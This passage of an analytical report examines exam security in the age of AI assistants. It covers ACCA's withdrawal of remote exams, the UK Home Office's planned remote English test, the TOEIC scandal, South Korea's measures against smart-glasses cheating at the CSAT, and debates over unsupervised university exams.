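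Nothing in the 2026 report suggests that the FRC ordered ACCA to end remote exams. The FRC's open requirements for ACCA concern registration and delays in audit enforcement, not exams. ACCA told students that its regulators had "fully endorsed" the security procedures for the remaining remote exams, though regulators can endorse procedures without knowing how many cheaters they catch.

The audit qualification also requires 36 months of supervised work experience, which is one safeguard that doesn't depend on exams. Someone who passed the exams by cheating would still have to satisfy an employer for three years. This might expose an accountant who knows very little, but probably not one who cheated on a single difficult paper.

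### What other professional bodies did

Brand told the Financial Times that "very few" high-stakes exams still allowed remote invigilation. Several British professional bodies do allow it.

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) said in 2024 that reports of cheating were still increasing. Yet it lets students choose either setting for its Certificate Level, the first stage of its main qualification, according to its *Exam centre versus remote invigilation* (July 2026). Remote candidates can often get a slot the same or the next day. They show one identity document instead of two, because software checks their identity biometrically, and they may not leave the room or pick up their phone. Remote exams may be less risky for ICAEW than for ACCA, because students who cheat at this level still have to pass harder exams later.

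The Association of Taxation Technicians kept its online exams too, but banned AI tools and required webcam monitoring, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). A ban makes it easier to punish a candidate who is caught, but does not make an AI assistant easier to detect.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for people who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, has brought back invigilated exams, a change the FRC welcomed. The institute's *New and updated resources for September exams* gives rules for invigilation both in person and online. Even remote supervision is an improvement for a body that had been holding exams without an invigilator, whereas ACCA was comparing remote supervision with a test centre.

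### The exception for countries without a centre

ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no centre, and they lead to the same qualification. It has members and students in 180 countries and centres in more than 90, so up to about half of the 180 may have no centre, although those countries probably have few candidates. ACCA says it has centres in "the vast majority of countries", which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

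The exception is hard to defend on security grounds alone. If cheating methods are outpacing the safeguards, this is happening in every country, and employers elsewhere may hire people who took these exams. ACCA justifies the exception by citing its commitment to open access, since these candidates might otherwise have to travel abroad for every paper or give up the qualification.

ACCA also argues that fewer remote exams will help keep its security procedures effective. This is plausible, because the same number of reviewers could spend more time on each recording. Removing the choice between home and a test centre may also lower the share of cheaters among home candidates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates intend to cheat. If candidates can choose, all 100 might sit the exam at home along with only 90 of the 900 honest candidates, so 53% of home candidates would be cheaters. If all 1,000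 had to sit at home because their country has no centre, the share would be 10%.

However, flags would be less reliable in the second case. The hypothetical detector from the first section would be right in about 93% of its flags in the first case and 57% in the second, and it would miss 40 cheaters in both.

To stop people claiming the exception unfairly, ACCA cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they selected, and gives no refund. This works only if ACCA can tell where the candidate is. A candidate at home could also copy the questions for someone who sits the exam later in a centre. ACCA reduces this risk by using different versions of its exams during the day.

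### Access and results since March 2026

The exception depends on the country, not on the distance to a centre. Students told PQ magazine that there was only one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall, and one expected a 280-mile round trip for each exam. LSAC exempts some people who live far from a centre, but ACCA's notice includes no similar exemption for British students. In *Withdrawal of remote exams*, on the OpenTuition forum, maggie8215 (2025) complained of having to use a whole day's holiday instead of three hours of leave.

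It is less clear whether disabled candidates may still test at home. ACCA's notice promises them support in centres but does not say they may sit exams remotely. Kingsley Napley, however, mentions medical needs as a ground for a remote exam, and VICTVS's *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026) says ACCA will review such requests case by case. VICTVS, which sells remote invigilation, also warns of unintended harm from the withdrawal.

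Overall, the number of candidates has not fallen.

| Session | Candidates | Same session a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 120,633 | 113,910 | +5.9% |
| March 2026 | 92,224 | 90,707 | +1.7% |
| June 2026 | 119,662 | 111,639 | +7.2% |

Growth slowed in March, the first session under the new rule. Some students may have brought an exam forward to December to take it at home, or postponed it while they looked for a centre. ACCA (2026) reported strong growth again in June. But if several hundred people had given up because they could not travel, new candidates elsewhere could easily have hidden the loss.

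Some students said they would watch the March pass rates for signs that cheating had inflated earlier results. Of the 11 papers with published rates for both sessions, pass rates rose between December (ACCA, 2026) and March in five, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The largest change was in Performance Management, which rose from 40% to 45%. The Audit and Assurance rate was 43%, the lowest since December 2023, according to PQ magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026).

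We can infer little about cheating from the overall pass rate. Suppose that 7% of session candidates took their exams at home and that a fifth of them passed only because they cheated. Moving everyone to centres would lower the overall pass rate by 1.4 percentage points, and the rates for single papers often change by more than that between sessions.

The number of students completing their final exams fell from 3,877 in March 2025 (The Accountant, 2025) to 3,334 in March 2026 (ACCA, 2026). Pass rates on the advanced papers mostly held steady or rose from December, so the fall more likely happened because fewer students were close to finishing. As with the LSAT, the results of people who moved from home to a centre would be better evidence.

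ACCA does not appear to have published any figures on misconduct since the change. Complaints to the FRC about all the professional bodies rose from 44 to 72 in 2025/26, but the FRC found no common theme and upheld none of them.

Test centres also have problems. PQ magazine's *Return of Blue Monday for ACCA exam sitters?* describes a day of computer failures in London, which may have been before the withdrawal. Exams due to start at 1.30 pm began at 5 pm at one centre, and another sent candidates home because the exams would not launch. Centres do not keep out every AI assistant. IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026) reports that the South Korean candidate with the miniature camera said he had also used it in an exam for public accountants.

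## The UK Home Office's plan for a remote English test

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, wants to replace the English tests that visa applicants sit in approved centres with its own Home Office English Language Test (HOELT), which they could take at home. It was planning this while LSAC and ACCA were moving candidates back to test centres. In late November 2026 it was still choosing a company to build and run the test.

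### The tests in use now

People applying for some UK visas or for citizenship may have to pass a secure English language test, according to UK Visas and Immigration's *Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)* (2020). The PIE News' *HOELT tender explores digital tests* (2025) lists four providers of approved tests in the UK: Pearson, LanguageCert, Trinity College London and IELTS. IELTS is a partnership of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the British Council and IDP Education. In the Home Office's *Immigration* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, migration minister Mike Tapp described the current test as "largely digital already, albeit sat in a physical test centre".

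The Home Office told MPs in November 2025 that it checks every such result, including whether the person named on it took the test. But it oversees only the centres it has approved. When an MP asked about proxy test-takers at IELTS centres overseas, it replied that it held no figures on the wider IELTS network, according to the parliamentary record on Beyond the Vote.

The new test is mainly for work visas. The PIE News understands that applicants for study visas will not have to take it, and that universities can keep choosing which tests they accept. For work visas, the government is raising the required level to the equivalent of A-level, the exam that British pupils take at 18. Some people who would have passed under the old rules will now fall just short and need only a little help to pass.

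### From test centres to "fully remote"

The Home Office did not start out with a remote test in mind. Its plans changed over 17 months.

| Notice to suppliers | Planned delivery |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | In person, with invigilators and identity checks at test centres |
| July 2025 | Test centres, with remote testing under consideration |
| September 2025 | Mainly remote, with centres where remote testing is not feasible |
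| November 2025 | Fully remote |
| January 2026 | Fully remote, with possible exceptions for local legal or technical constraints |

On 28 November the Home Office (2025) invited bids for a test that candidates could take wherever they chose, "provided secure test conditions are met". It estimated the contract's value at £680 million, or £816 million with VAT, down from £1.13 billion in the original plan. The contract would run for five years from December 2026, and the Home Office could extend it by up to three years. The estimated value is not guaranteed, because the Home Office declined to forecast how many people would take the test.

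Ministers' descriptions of the decision are hard to reconcile with these documents. On 31 March 2026, in the Home Office's *Immigration* (2026), Tapp promised a full cyber security assessment "before any decision can be made to formally include remote testing". By then the Home Office had been asking for a fully remote service for four months, and under its published timetable the first full bids had been due on 2 March. Tapp may have meant that nothing was final until the Home Office signed a contract, but a bidder who had designed a remote service could hardly have switched to a network of test centres at that stage.

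The Home Office had expected to choose a supplier by 16 November 2026. On 25 November, Lord Collins told the House of Lords that officials were still examining how bidders would verify candidates' identities, according to PrepEx, a company that sells English-test preparation. PrepEx's *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026) found no award notice on 26 November.

In the Home Office's *Visas* (2026), Tapp gave late 2027 or early 2028 as the date for introducing the test. Another minister, Lord Hanson, said that testing the service could take up to 15 months. Even if work had begun on 1 December 2026, the full 15 months would have run to the end of February 2028, so a late contract award makes late 2027 unlikely. For now, applicants take the approved tests in centres.

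### What the government expects to gain

In the Home Office's *Immigration* (2026), Lord Hanson listed three expected benefits: easier access for applicants, stronger protection against fraud, and better value for applicants and taxpayers.

A remote test could make access easier for applicants who have a suitable computer, a reliable connection and a private room. The Home Office had planned for about 268 test centres in 142 countries, which would have left applicants in dozens of countries without one. Even where there is a centre, reaching it may take a long journey and several days off work.

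The financial benefit comes mostly from changing who receives the fees. The present providers keep what applicants pay, and the Home Office gets nothing towards the cost of overseeing them. Under the new contract, some of the money would go to UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that decides applications. In the Home Office's *English Language* (2026), Tapp confirmed that the department had not published an estimate of this gain or a comparison with a test that combined digital security and in-person supervision. The gain gives the department a financial interest in its plan, but it is not in itself an argument for remote testing, because a Home Office test in centres could presumably also have returned some of the fees.

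Applicants might save on travel, but the test itself may not be cheaper. The Home Office will regulate the fee but has not said how much it will be.

The claim about fraud is the most disputed. Tapp argues that the Home Office would have "much greater visibility and control" and could use identification technology from its other services. This is plausible for impersonation. If the department holds a video of the test, it can compare the test-taker's face with the visa applicant's, so a stand-in would have to look like the applicant.

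Someone who takes their own test with an AI assistant passes every identity check. Reading and writing tasks are an obvious target because a language model can answer most of them well. Speaking is probably harder to fake because the candidate still has to pronounce the model's reply fluently. The Home Office plans one version of the test with only speaking and listening, and another that adds reading and writing.

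### Security in the bids and the written answers

The Home Office is scoring bids out of 100, with 60 points for quality and 40 for price. Identity verification, integrity and security are worth 4 points each, incident management 3 and audits 2. Social value, a standard part of British public contracts, is worth 10. A bidder that scored 7 out of 10 instead of 9 on each of the three main security questions would lose only about 2.4 points overall and might recover them with a lower price.

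Security may matter more than its weight in the scoring suggests, because the Home Office also set minimum scores for critical questions and could ask bidders to demonstrate their systems in set scenarios, on a pass-or-fail basis. The Home Office has not made public how strict these requirements are. Lord Hanson promised that the department would adopt "only those solutions that demonstrably maintain the high level of assurance required".

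He gave his most detailed account of the safeguards only after a peer pressed him. In January 2026 he was asked about the risks of an online-only test, how the government would monitor fraud, and what level of fraud would make it reconsider. In the Home Office's *English Language* (2026), he replied that the department would treat every case seriously, but gave no level. Baroness Spielman then asked whether the government would "now answer the question put". On 5 February the Home Office (2026) replied more fully that "all delivery models whether paper-based, in-person, or remote carry fraud risks". It listed two-stage identity checks, monitoring during the test, tamper-proof systems, "mystery shopping" and annual independent audits, but still did not say what level of fraud would make the government reconsider.

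Mystery shopping is the most useful item on this list because it sends planted cheaters through the real service. If the Home Office sent 200 planted cheaters and the supplier caught 150, the true sensitivity for those methods would probably lie between about 68% and 81%. The Home Office would learn little about AI assistance unless enough of the 200 used it. It could also run the same scripts in today's centres to find out whether the remote test is safer, but only until those centres stop offering the present tests.

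Asked whether there would be a trial, Tapp said the service would go through private and public test phases, each with criteria that it "must" meet before expanding. He did not say whether the criteria would include a detection rate.

The Home Office also expects the supplier to plan for when someone gets round the security. The supplier must be able to suspend testing, investigate, and protect the integrity of results already issued. Suspension is harder for a fully remote service. When LSAC stopped home testing, most of its candidates could go to a centre. If the new test replaced the current ones and their centres closed, a suspension could leave visa applicants with no test.

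The test's possible effects on different groups of applicants will be fully assessed only after the Home Office has chosen a supplier, though before the test goes live. If the chosen software often fails to detect dark-skinned faces, discovering this so late would be expensive. The Home Office accepted in August 2026 that some people may need an alternative to the remote test, according to PrepEx's *What is the HOELT?* (2026), but it has not explained who would qualify or where they would go.

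### IELTS withdraws

On 17 March 2026, IELTS (2026) announced that it would not bid. It had told the Home Office during the tender that a fully remote test carried inherent risks, and it wanted in-person supervision combined with digital security. A spokesperson said the plan relied on "unproven technologies and practices", according to The PIE News' *IELTS withdraws from HOELT bid over test security concerns* (2026). The Home Office replied that it wanted a provider that would meet the highest standards of data security and fraud prevention.

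IELTS gave up the chance of such a large contract, which suggests that it meant what it said. But the contract had also become less attractive to the partnership. The British Council and IDP have large networks of test centres, which would have been a major advantage under the original plan but would matter little under a remote one. IDP was already under pressure, having told investors that it expected to run 18% to 20% fewer IELTS tests in its 2025 financial year. And if the Home Office abandoned the remote plan, IELTS could keep selling its approved tests in centres.

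Michael Goodine, a consultant to testing companies who writes TOEFL Resources (2026), noticed a tension in the partnership's position: IELTS itself sells a home test used for admission to universities in the UK and elsewhere. University admission is also high-stakes, and candidates could use the same hidden phones and helpers on the home test. IELTS could answer that a visa still needs stronger proof than a university place, and its statement stressed decisions about who may live in the UK.

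Pearson, which had been one of the favourites for the Home Office contract, ended its home tests in 2024, shortly after reports of widespread cheating on them.

Cambridge followed the withdrawal with a report on 6 May. According to Times Higher Education, its main recommendation is to keep test centres as the preferred setting until remote providers can show that their security is good enough. For remote tests that go ahead, Cambridge wants trained proctors, lockdown browsers and statistical checks after the test, because some weaknesses can't be seen during it. It also warns that remote tests may disadvantage people who are less used to computers. The recommendations are sensible, but they also favour Cambridge, which owns a test designed for centres. The article gives no measured detection rates for either setting.

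Susan Kinnear, an expert on English proficiency at the University of Dundee who does not sell a test, set a similar condition. She would accept a digital-first approach only if independent research could fully verify its results, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026).

### The argument in Parliament

Blake Stephenson, a Conservative MP, has led opposition to the plan in the House of Commons. The PIE News' *MPs slam HOELT as debate over international students continues* (2026) reports that he told a debate on 3 June he had seen cheats defeat remote safeguards with cheap equipment from Amazon. He also pointed out that Britain does not allow remote-only testing for driving theory, GCSEs (the exams pupils take at 16) or the Life in the UK test for settlement and citizenship.

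The comparison is awkward for the government, though nearly all of these candidates are in Britain and can reach a school or test centre fairly easily. Visa applicants are spread across the world, so a remote test saves them more travel, but they may also have more to gain by cheating.

In an article for the website ConservativeHome, Stephenson wrongly describes the planned tests as unsupervised. The Home Office requires active monitoring during the test, although a remote proctor may notice much less than an invigilator in the room. He adds that the Australian and Canadian immigration authorities have rejected fully remote English tests. If so, Britain would be taking a risk that two countries with similar visa systems have declined to take. Tapp has presented this early adoption as innovation, calling the service "one of the first primarily remote language testing services for government".

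Some concern also comes from within the governing party. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, asked in the June debate whether a fully remote test could be as secure as a supervised one. Cambridge University Press & Assessment is based in his constituency.

### What remote providers reply

Michael Lynas, Duolingo's UK director, called the choice of a digital test a "landmark decision" and said digital models offered "greater accessibility, stronger security and higher accuracy", according to The PIE News' *UK government seeks “fully remote” HOELT test as tender process intensifies* (2025). Duolingo's English test has always been remote, so the Home Office's change of plan turned the company from an outsider into an obvious contender. Duolingo has not publicly confirmed making a final offer, and the Home Office has not named any bidders.

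Duolingo's published evidence doesn't settle whether its security is stronger than a test centre's. Duolingo didn't report how many attempts were made in its test with former spies, and when it planted false flags in an experiment, proctors often upheld them. Duolingo deserves credit for publishing the second result, but it gives visa applicants reason to worry.

Wallace Dalrymple of the testing company PSI makes a broader case for remote exams in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair and able to* (Dalrymple, 2026), arguing that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without making results less trustworthy. Layers help if they fail independently. If three checks each miss half of all cheaters at random, only one cheater in eight gets past all three. But a silent phone outside the camera's view may defeat the gaze check, the audio check and the lockdown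 browser together, so using all three may be hardly better than using one.

Goodine thinks critics are too quick to treat all remote tests alike. Early ones ran in an ordinary web browser while one proctor watched a dozen people. Later ones added their own secure browsers, second cameras, review of recordings and some deepfake detection. He says that some widely accepted tests still use the oldest technology and that the institutions relying on their scores often can't tell the difference. So even if IELTS withdrew because it couldn't run a secure remote test, another provider might be able to. Goodine expects the remote format to help Duolingo, LanguageCert and ETS in particular.

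### The TOEIC scandal

ETS has been at the centre of a British visa-testing scandal before. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of organised cheating at test centres for the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), an ETS test that the Home Office then accepted for student visas. At one session stand-ins took the test for the registered candidates, and at another an invigilator read out the answers.

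ETS rechecked the speaking tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014. It used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice under several names, and human listeners then checked the matches. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported in 2019 that ETS had classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, leaving 3% free of suspicion. An invalid result meant that ETS believed somebody else had taken the speaking test. A result could be questionable simply because the candidate had used a centre where many other results were invalid.

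The Home Office treated an invalid result as proof of cheating and cancelled or refused visas on that basis. People with questionable results could generally have an interview or take another test. The National Audit Office counted about 2,500 people who had been forcibly removed from the country by March 2019, and another 7,200 who had left after the Home Office began to act. Courts had convicted 25 people of organising or assisting the fraud.

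Many of the accused insisted that they had taken the test themselves. Some lost their university places and fees, and spent years trying to clear their names. By March 2019, the accused had won about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals. These wins don't show how many people were innocent, because an appeal can succeed for other reasons, such as family life in Britain, and an innocent person may lose or never appeal.

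Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Home Office had rushed to accuse students without checking whether the evidence was reliable. PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating* reports that the committee blamed "systemic failure by a private company" and compared the affair to the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office treated long-settled, mostly Caribbean-born residents as illegal immigrants.

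Nobody knows how many results were wrongly invalidated. There was clearly cheating on a large scale, and the voice matches may mostly have been right. But about 33,900 tests, 58% of the 58,459, were found invalid. Even if 98% of those findings were correct, nearly 700 results would have been wrongly invalidated. If 95% were correct, the number would be about 1,700.

The scandal weakens the case for relying on test centres. A locked room and an identity check offer no protection if the people running the centre take part in the fraud. A remote test has an advantage here because the supplier can assign a proctor at random from another country, and a candidate can't easily bribe someone without knowing who it will be. The supplier also keeps a recording that a second person can review. But a cheating service that can help candidates at home doesn't need to control a centre, and a method that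 works against the supplier's software in one country may work in all of them.

A remote test could also make another mass invalidation easier. ETS had voice recordings to search, and the new supplier would probably also have video, typing and device data for everyone. It could run a new detector over several years of results as soon as it learned of a cheating method. Even a low false-positive rate could then produce many false accusations at once. Those accused would have to explain a recording from months or years earlier, and some would have to do so from abroad after losing their visas.

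The Public Accounts Committee also questioned officials in private about the new test, and its chair wrote to the head of the Home Office about it on 1 June 2026 (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Home Office*, 2026). The department replied a week later. The Home Office has not yet published the procedure for applicants to challenge a cancelled result.

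## AI glasses and phones in supervised exam halls

LSAC and ACCA moved most of their candidates into test centres because they considered the centres more secure than candidates' homes. But a South Korean candidate came first in the national tax accountant exam after cheating in a supervised hall with a miniature camera, a phone and AI.

The candidate averaged 99.375 points in the first round, with full marks in tax law, according to *AI 안경 컨닝 막을 최후의 보루* (2026) in the business newspaper Financial News. The 34-year-old's scores drew suspicion after he discussed them in interviews, according to *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* by Kim Tong-hyung of the Associated Press (2026). He confessed on 15 November in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel. Suspicion seems to have started with his scores, not with anything a supervisor saw. If he had used the same equipment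 and only just passed, probably nobody would have investigated.

### Smart glasses in Asian exam halls

Smart glasses fit a camera, and often a small display, into a frame that can look almost ordinary. In *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*, Jung Min-ho (2026) describes trying a pair in a Seoul optician's shop. The glasses showed correct answers to four mock maths questions in under ten seconds, but sometimes misread a question or stopped responding.

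Liu's *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams* (2026), a CNN investigation published in June, includes the first two cases reported in South Korea. *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효* (2026), from the news site iNews24, adds two more cases, from October.

| Date in 2026 | Exam | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | English test that South Korean employers use in hiring | Supervisors caught two people in separate incidents |
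| By June | Entrance exam for a medical school in Taiwan | Proctors noticed a candidate staring oddly and found that the frame gave off heat; the university began reviewing its rules |
| 3 October | University of Seoul essay exam | The candidate received a three-year ban from university entrance exams |
| 10 October | Yonsei University essay exam | Supervisors caught one candidate |

South Korea's state-run qualification exams had another five cases by October, according to Jung. Several Chinese provinces inspected candidates' eyewear at the gaokao in June, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Smart glasses off, please* (2026).

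Thomas Corbin, who studies these devices at Deakin University in Australia, told CNN that many more cases must go unreported. He is probably right, since the candidate in Taiwan gave the proctors two clues that a calmer candidate with cooler glasses might not have given.

### Four days to prepare for 550,000 candidates

South Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), took place on 19 November, four days after the confession. More than 550,000 people had registered to take it at about 1,300 sites. The government considered a delay. According to iNews24's *수능 시험장 전파 차단 불가능* (2026), vice education minister Choi Eun-ok said a delay could have lasted two weeks at most, and the disruption would have outweighed the benefit of better checks.

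The government instead added 8,400 supervisors, six or seven per site. They were to inspect every pair of glasses before the exam, watch for smart glasses throughout, and put stickers over shirt buttons in case one hid a camera. CNA's *South Korea to check students after exam candidate used AI to cheat* (2026) adds collars to the list. Anyone who failed to hand in a phone, smartwatch or other banned device would count as a cheater, whether or not they used it. The government also said it would lengthen the ban for cheating from one year to ten.

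Officials planned to expose hidden phones by sending a national emergency alert shortly before the exam. The alert would make nearly every phone in the country buzz for about ten seconds. Users can't block this kind of alert, but it reaches only phones that are switched on. President Lee Jae Myung asked officials to consider more alerts at unpredictable times during the exam.

Supervisors had 30 minutes for these checks, because candidates had to be seated by 8.10 and the exam began at 8.40. In a room of 25 candidates, one supervisor would have had 72 seconds to check each person's glasses, buttons and belongings. Choi said that was enough, but it does not allow for a thorough search.

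Staff used metal detectors only on candidates who aroused suspicion. Choi explained that lunchboxes and keys would set the detectors off, and that opening bags or searching bodies would need a legal basis.

### What supervisors found

The education ministry reported the results to parliament on 27 November. The figures below come from Kwak (2026), *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배*. The total and the "other" figure for 2025 are calculated from the 69.9% increase he gives.

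| Violations | 2025 exam | 2026 exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 | 3.6 times as many |
| Other | 248 | 362 | +46% |
| Total | 279 | 474 | +70% |

AI glasses can't explain the 46% rise in other violations, so stricter supervision probably accounts for part of the increase. If stricter supervision had raised device cases by the same proportion, there would have been about 45 instead of 112. The remaining cases could be due to more people bringing devices, or to supervisors looking hardest for them.

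Most of the 112 may not have cheated, since having a device was enough to be counted. The ministry filed criminal complaints in only six serious cases. Three people had photographed questions with a phone in the toilet, one had used a phone in the exam room, one had photographed questions with a small camera, and one had smart glasses. Phones were involved in four of the six cases, despite the attention to glasses and buttons. This may be partly because phones are easier to find.

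The toilet cases show the limits of escorting candidates, since a supervisor can't reasonably watch what happens inside.

A human in the room can also notice behaviour that a device check would miss. *수능 AI 부정행위자, 이렇게 커닝했다* (2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes a candidate who wrote down answers in the maths exam without working them out. A supervisor became suspicious and demanded the candidate's glasses.

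Nobody knows how many cheaters the supervisors missed. Education minister Choi Kyo-jin had said he could not guarantee that supervisors would detect every case. Kim Na-ri (2026) reports in *한성숙 “미적발 사례도 끝까지 추적”* that Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised afterwards to trace those who had escaped detection.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said it would be difficult for global AI companies to build a filter just for South Korea, like those Chinese companies use for the gaokao, but that they had agreed in principle to cooperate with investigations after the exam. They could, for instance, check their records for photographs of exam pages, though these records would not cover models that people run themselves. Old exam papers may also show whether a candidate worked out the answers, but one member of parliament said that 73 schools had destroyed the previous year's papers too early.

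Universities tightened security at their own essay exams in the following weeks. *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) describes metal detectors, clothing checks and disposable aprons. By 25 November, 14 universities had held exams without catching anyone using a smart device. The checks may have deterred cheating, or staff may have missed it.

### Why the halls did not jam phone signals

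Some South Koreans called for jammers in exam halls to stop glasses and phones from reaching online AI assistants. One obstacle is Article 29 of the country's Radio Waves Act, which allows jamming only in exceptional public safety cases, such as military operations and counter-terrorism, according to Ahn (2026), in *이통사, 수능시험장 와이파이 차단할 듯*.

Bae called blocking the signal impossible with current technology. The telecoms staff Ahn quotes gave a narrower reason, saying they could not cut off a school without also cutting off its neighbours. Jamming would also have stopped hidden phones from receiving the emergency alert that was meant to expose them.

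The government settled for switching off public Wi-Fi within 100 metres of every site for 24 hours, as Hong (2026) reports in *수능 D-1, 시험장 반경 100m 와이파이 전면 차단*. This probably achieved little, because phones can use the mobile network instead, and glasses can connect through a phone.

A device that only detects radio transmissions would not disturb people nearby, though it might pick up their phones. The ministry said it could not introduce radio detectors or thermal cameras in time for this year's exam, according to the news site Insight's *전파탐지기·열화상카메라 올해 수능 적용 어렵다* (2026). Choi Eun-ok told parliament on 27 November that a device for detecting smart glasses was close to going on sale, but that radio detectors needed more development. The ministry hopes to have them for the 2027 exam and plans to use metal detectors at the entrances.

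### Ofqual's letter and the figures for England

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, was already worried about wearable devices. Its head, Ian Bauckham, said in June that it had to "move really fast" on them (Kenney, 2026, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*).

Ofqual wrote to the exam boards on 18 November, the day before the South Korean exam. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) asked them to explain before 30 November how they were assessing the risk from wearable technology, what they were doing to prevent its misuse and help schools, and what else they thought was needed. Ofqual expects them to make sure that invigilators and other relevant staff are trained in time for the summer 2027 exams.

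Bauckham added that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone", but left the boards to suggest other measures. The letter does not require searches or set a target for how many devices invigilators should find. Training will help most with devices that look or behave oddly, but manufacturers are making smart glasses look increasingly like ordinary ones.

The same letter says it is increasingly hard to tell whether students wrote unsupervised work themselves. Ofqual will soon propose changes to such assessments in A-level history and English. If it moves more of the marks into exam halls, security there will matter even more.

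Exam boards penalised 4,735 students in summer 2025, or 0.3% of the total, according to the latest official figures in Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Of the 5,025 proven cases, 2,225 involved a phone or another communication device, up from 2,140 the year before. Where a device was the only offence, the student lost the chance to receive the qualification in 24% of cases, lost marks in 55%, and received a warning in 20%.

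These figures don't show how many students used AI in the hall. The device category includes smartwatches and doesn't distinguish a phone forgotten in a pocket from one used to get answers. Ofqual counts about 100 cases of AI misuse as a form of plagiarism, but that category mainly concerns coursework.

England had about 1.6 device cases per 1,000 students, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 candidates at the South Korean exam. English students take many exams over several weeks, so they have more chances to forget a phone, and South Korean candidates had just heard days of warnings. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that English students cheat eight times as much.

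### What a hall can control

An exam hall still gives staff powers that a remote proctor lacks.

| | Exam hall | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Staff can handle glasses and check sleeves and pockets | The proctor sees only what the candidate shows the camera |
| Devices | Staff can collect them at the door | The candidate decides what stays in the room |
| Exam equipment | The exam body can supply the paper or computer | The candidate usually owns the computer |
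| Suspicious behaviour | A supervisor can walk over and take a device away | The proctor can give a warning or end the session |

Staff don't always use these powers well. In Caveon's undercover tests, about half of the testers got a phone into the exam room. Supervisors may also hesitate to confront a candidate during an exam that could decide their future. In South Korea, supervisors are often teachers, and one teachers' union has protested that the system puts too much of the risk on them. The ministry now promises them higher pay and more support against unfair complaints and lawsuits.

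The greatest advantage of an exam hall may be that staff can resolve false alarms on the spot. Suppose that 275,000 candidates wear glasses, 50 of them smart glasses, and that supervisors suspect 90% of the smart pairs and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. They would stop 45 cheaters and about 275 honest candidates, so only 14% of their suspicions would be correct. A remote proctor with the same error rates might have to flag all 320 for an investigation that takes weeks, whereas a supervisor can inspect the glasses and return an ordinary pair in about a minute.

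### What the checks cost honest candidates

Even a short check can unsettle candidates. *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026) includes an interview with Shin Ha-seong, who was anxious that supervisors would mistake his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses for smart ones and had heard of others switching to metal frames. Another student, Yong Ye-jun, complained that the rules kept changing that week and he no longer knew what to pack.

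Candidates can also come to suspect one another. Kim Moon-soo, a member of parliament, told the ministry that people were worried a proposed 100 million won reward for reporting cheating would teach students the wrong values.

Stricter checks would burden some candidates more than others. Candidates with poor eyesight can't leave their glasses at the door. Many hearing aids connect wirelessly to a phone, as do many of the sensors that people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar. These devices could set off a radio detector, and an insulin pump could set off a metal detector, so candidates who use them might be searched at every exam. Jamming Bluetooth could also disconnect a sensor from the phone that warns the candidate of dangerously low blood sugar.

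An exam body can approve medical devices in advance, but supervisors still have to tell an approved hearing aid from an earpiece that looks like one. They may need to ask about a candidate's health to do so, and a crowded exam room minutes before the start is a bad place for that conversation.

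## What institutions that rely on exam results could change

South Korea's extra checks protected an exam that was already held in halls. Many British universities still let students sit exams at home unsupervised, and a public dispute over what should replace these exams began in 2026.

### The dispute over unsupervised exams

In August 2026 the London think tank Policy Exchange published *Evidence of Learning Through Assessment*, a report by Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University. Newton, who also co-wrote the review of cheating surveys, wants universities to stop using unsupervised remote exams immediately, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). The report's main figures first appeared in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* (Newton and Draper, 2025) and came from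 freedom of information requests to 133 universities in June 2024.

| Exams that counted towards a grade, 2023–24 | Universities |
|---|---|
| Set online remote exams | 93 of 119 (78%) |
| Monitored at least some of them | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Monitored all of them | 9 of 89 (10%) |
| Had no plans to cut the number of unmonitored exams the next year | 47 of 67 (70%) |

The 10% is a share of the universities that set remote exams, though some news reports describe it as a share of all universities. It may overstate how many supervised their students, because a university that used only a lockdown browser counted as monitoring. The figures were also two years old when Policy Exchange published them, and some universities may have changed their exams since.

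Newton's case rests partly on how well AI models do on exams. Newton and Draper cite a score of 94% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the UK's medical licensing assessment. They also describe an experiment in which researchers mixed ChatGPT's answers with real students' exam scripts. On average, markers gave ChatGPT's answers higher marks than the students', and they almost never suspected that anything was wrong.

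Newton's other main argument is that home exams were unfair, because many universities told students to work under exam conditions but did nothing to enforce this. Students who obeyed risked lower grades than classmates who didn't. Newton also thinks universities have little reason to fix the problem, because they mark their own students and compete in league tables. He argues that employers then stop trusting degrees and set their own tests. His example is the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, which replaced exams run by law schools in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, and the regulator's stated concern was uneven standards between law schools, so the example shows what can happen when trust in grades falls but is not evidence about the effect of AI.

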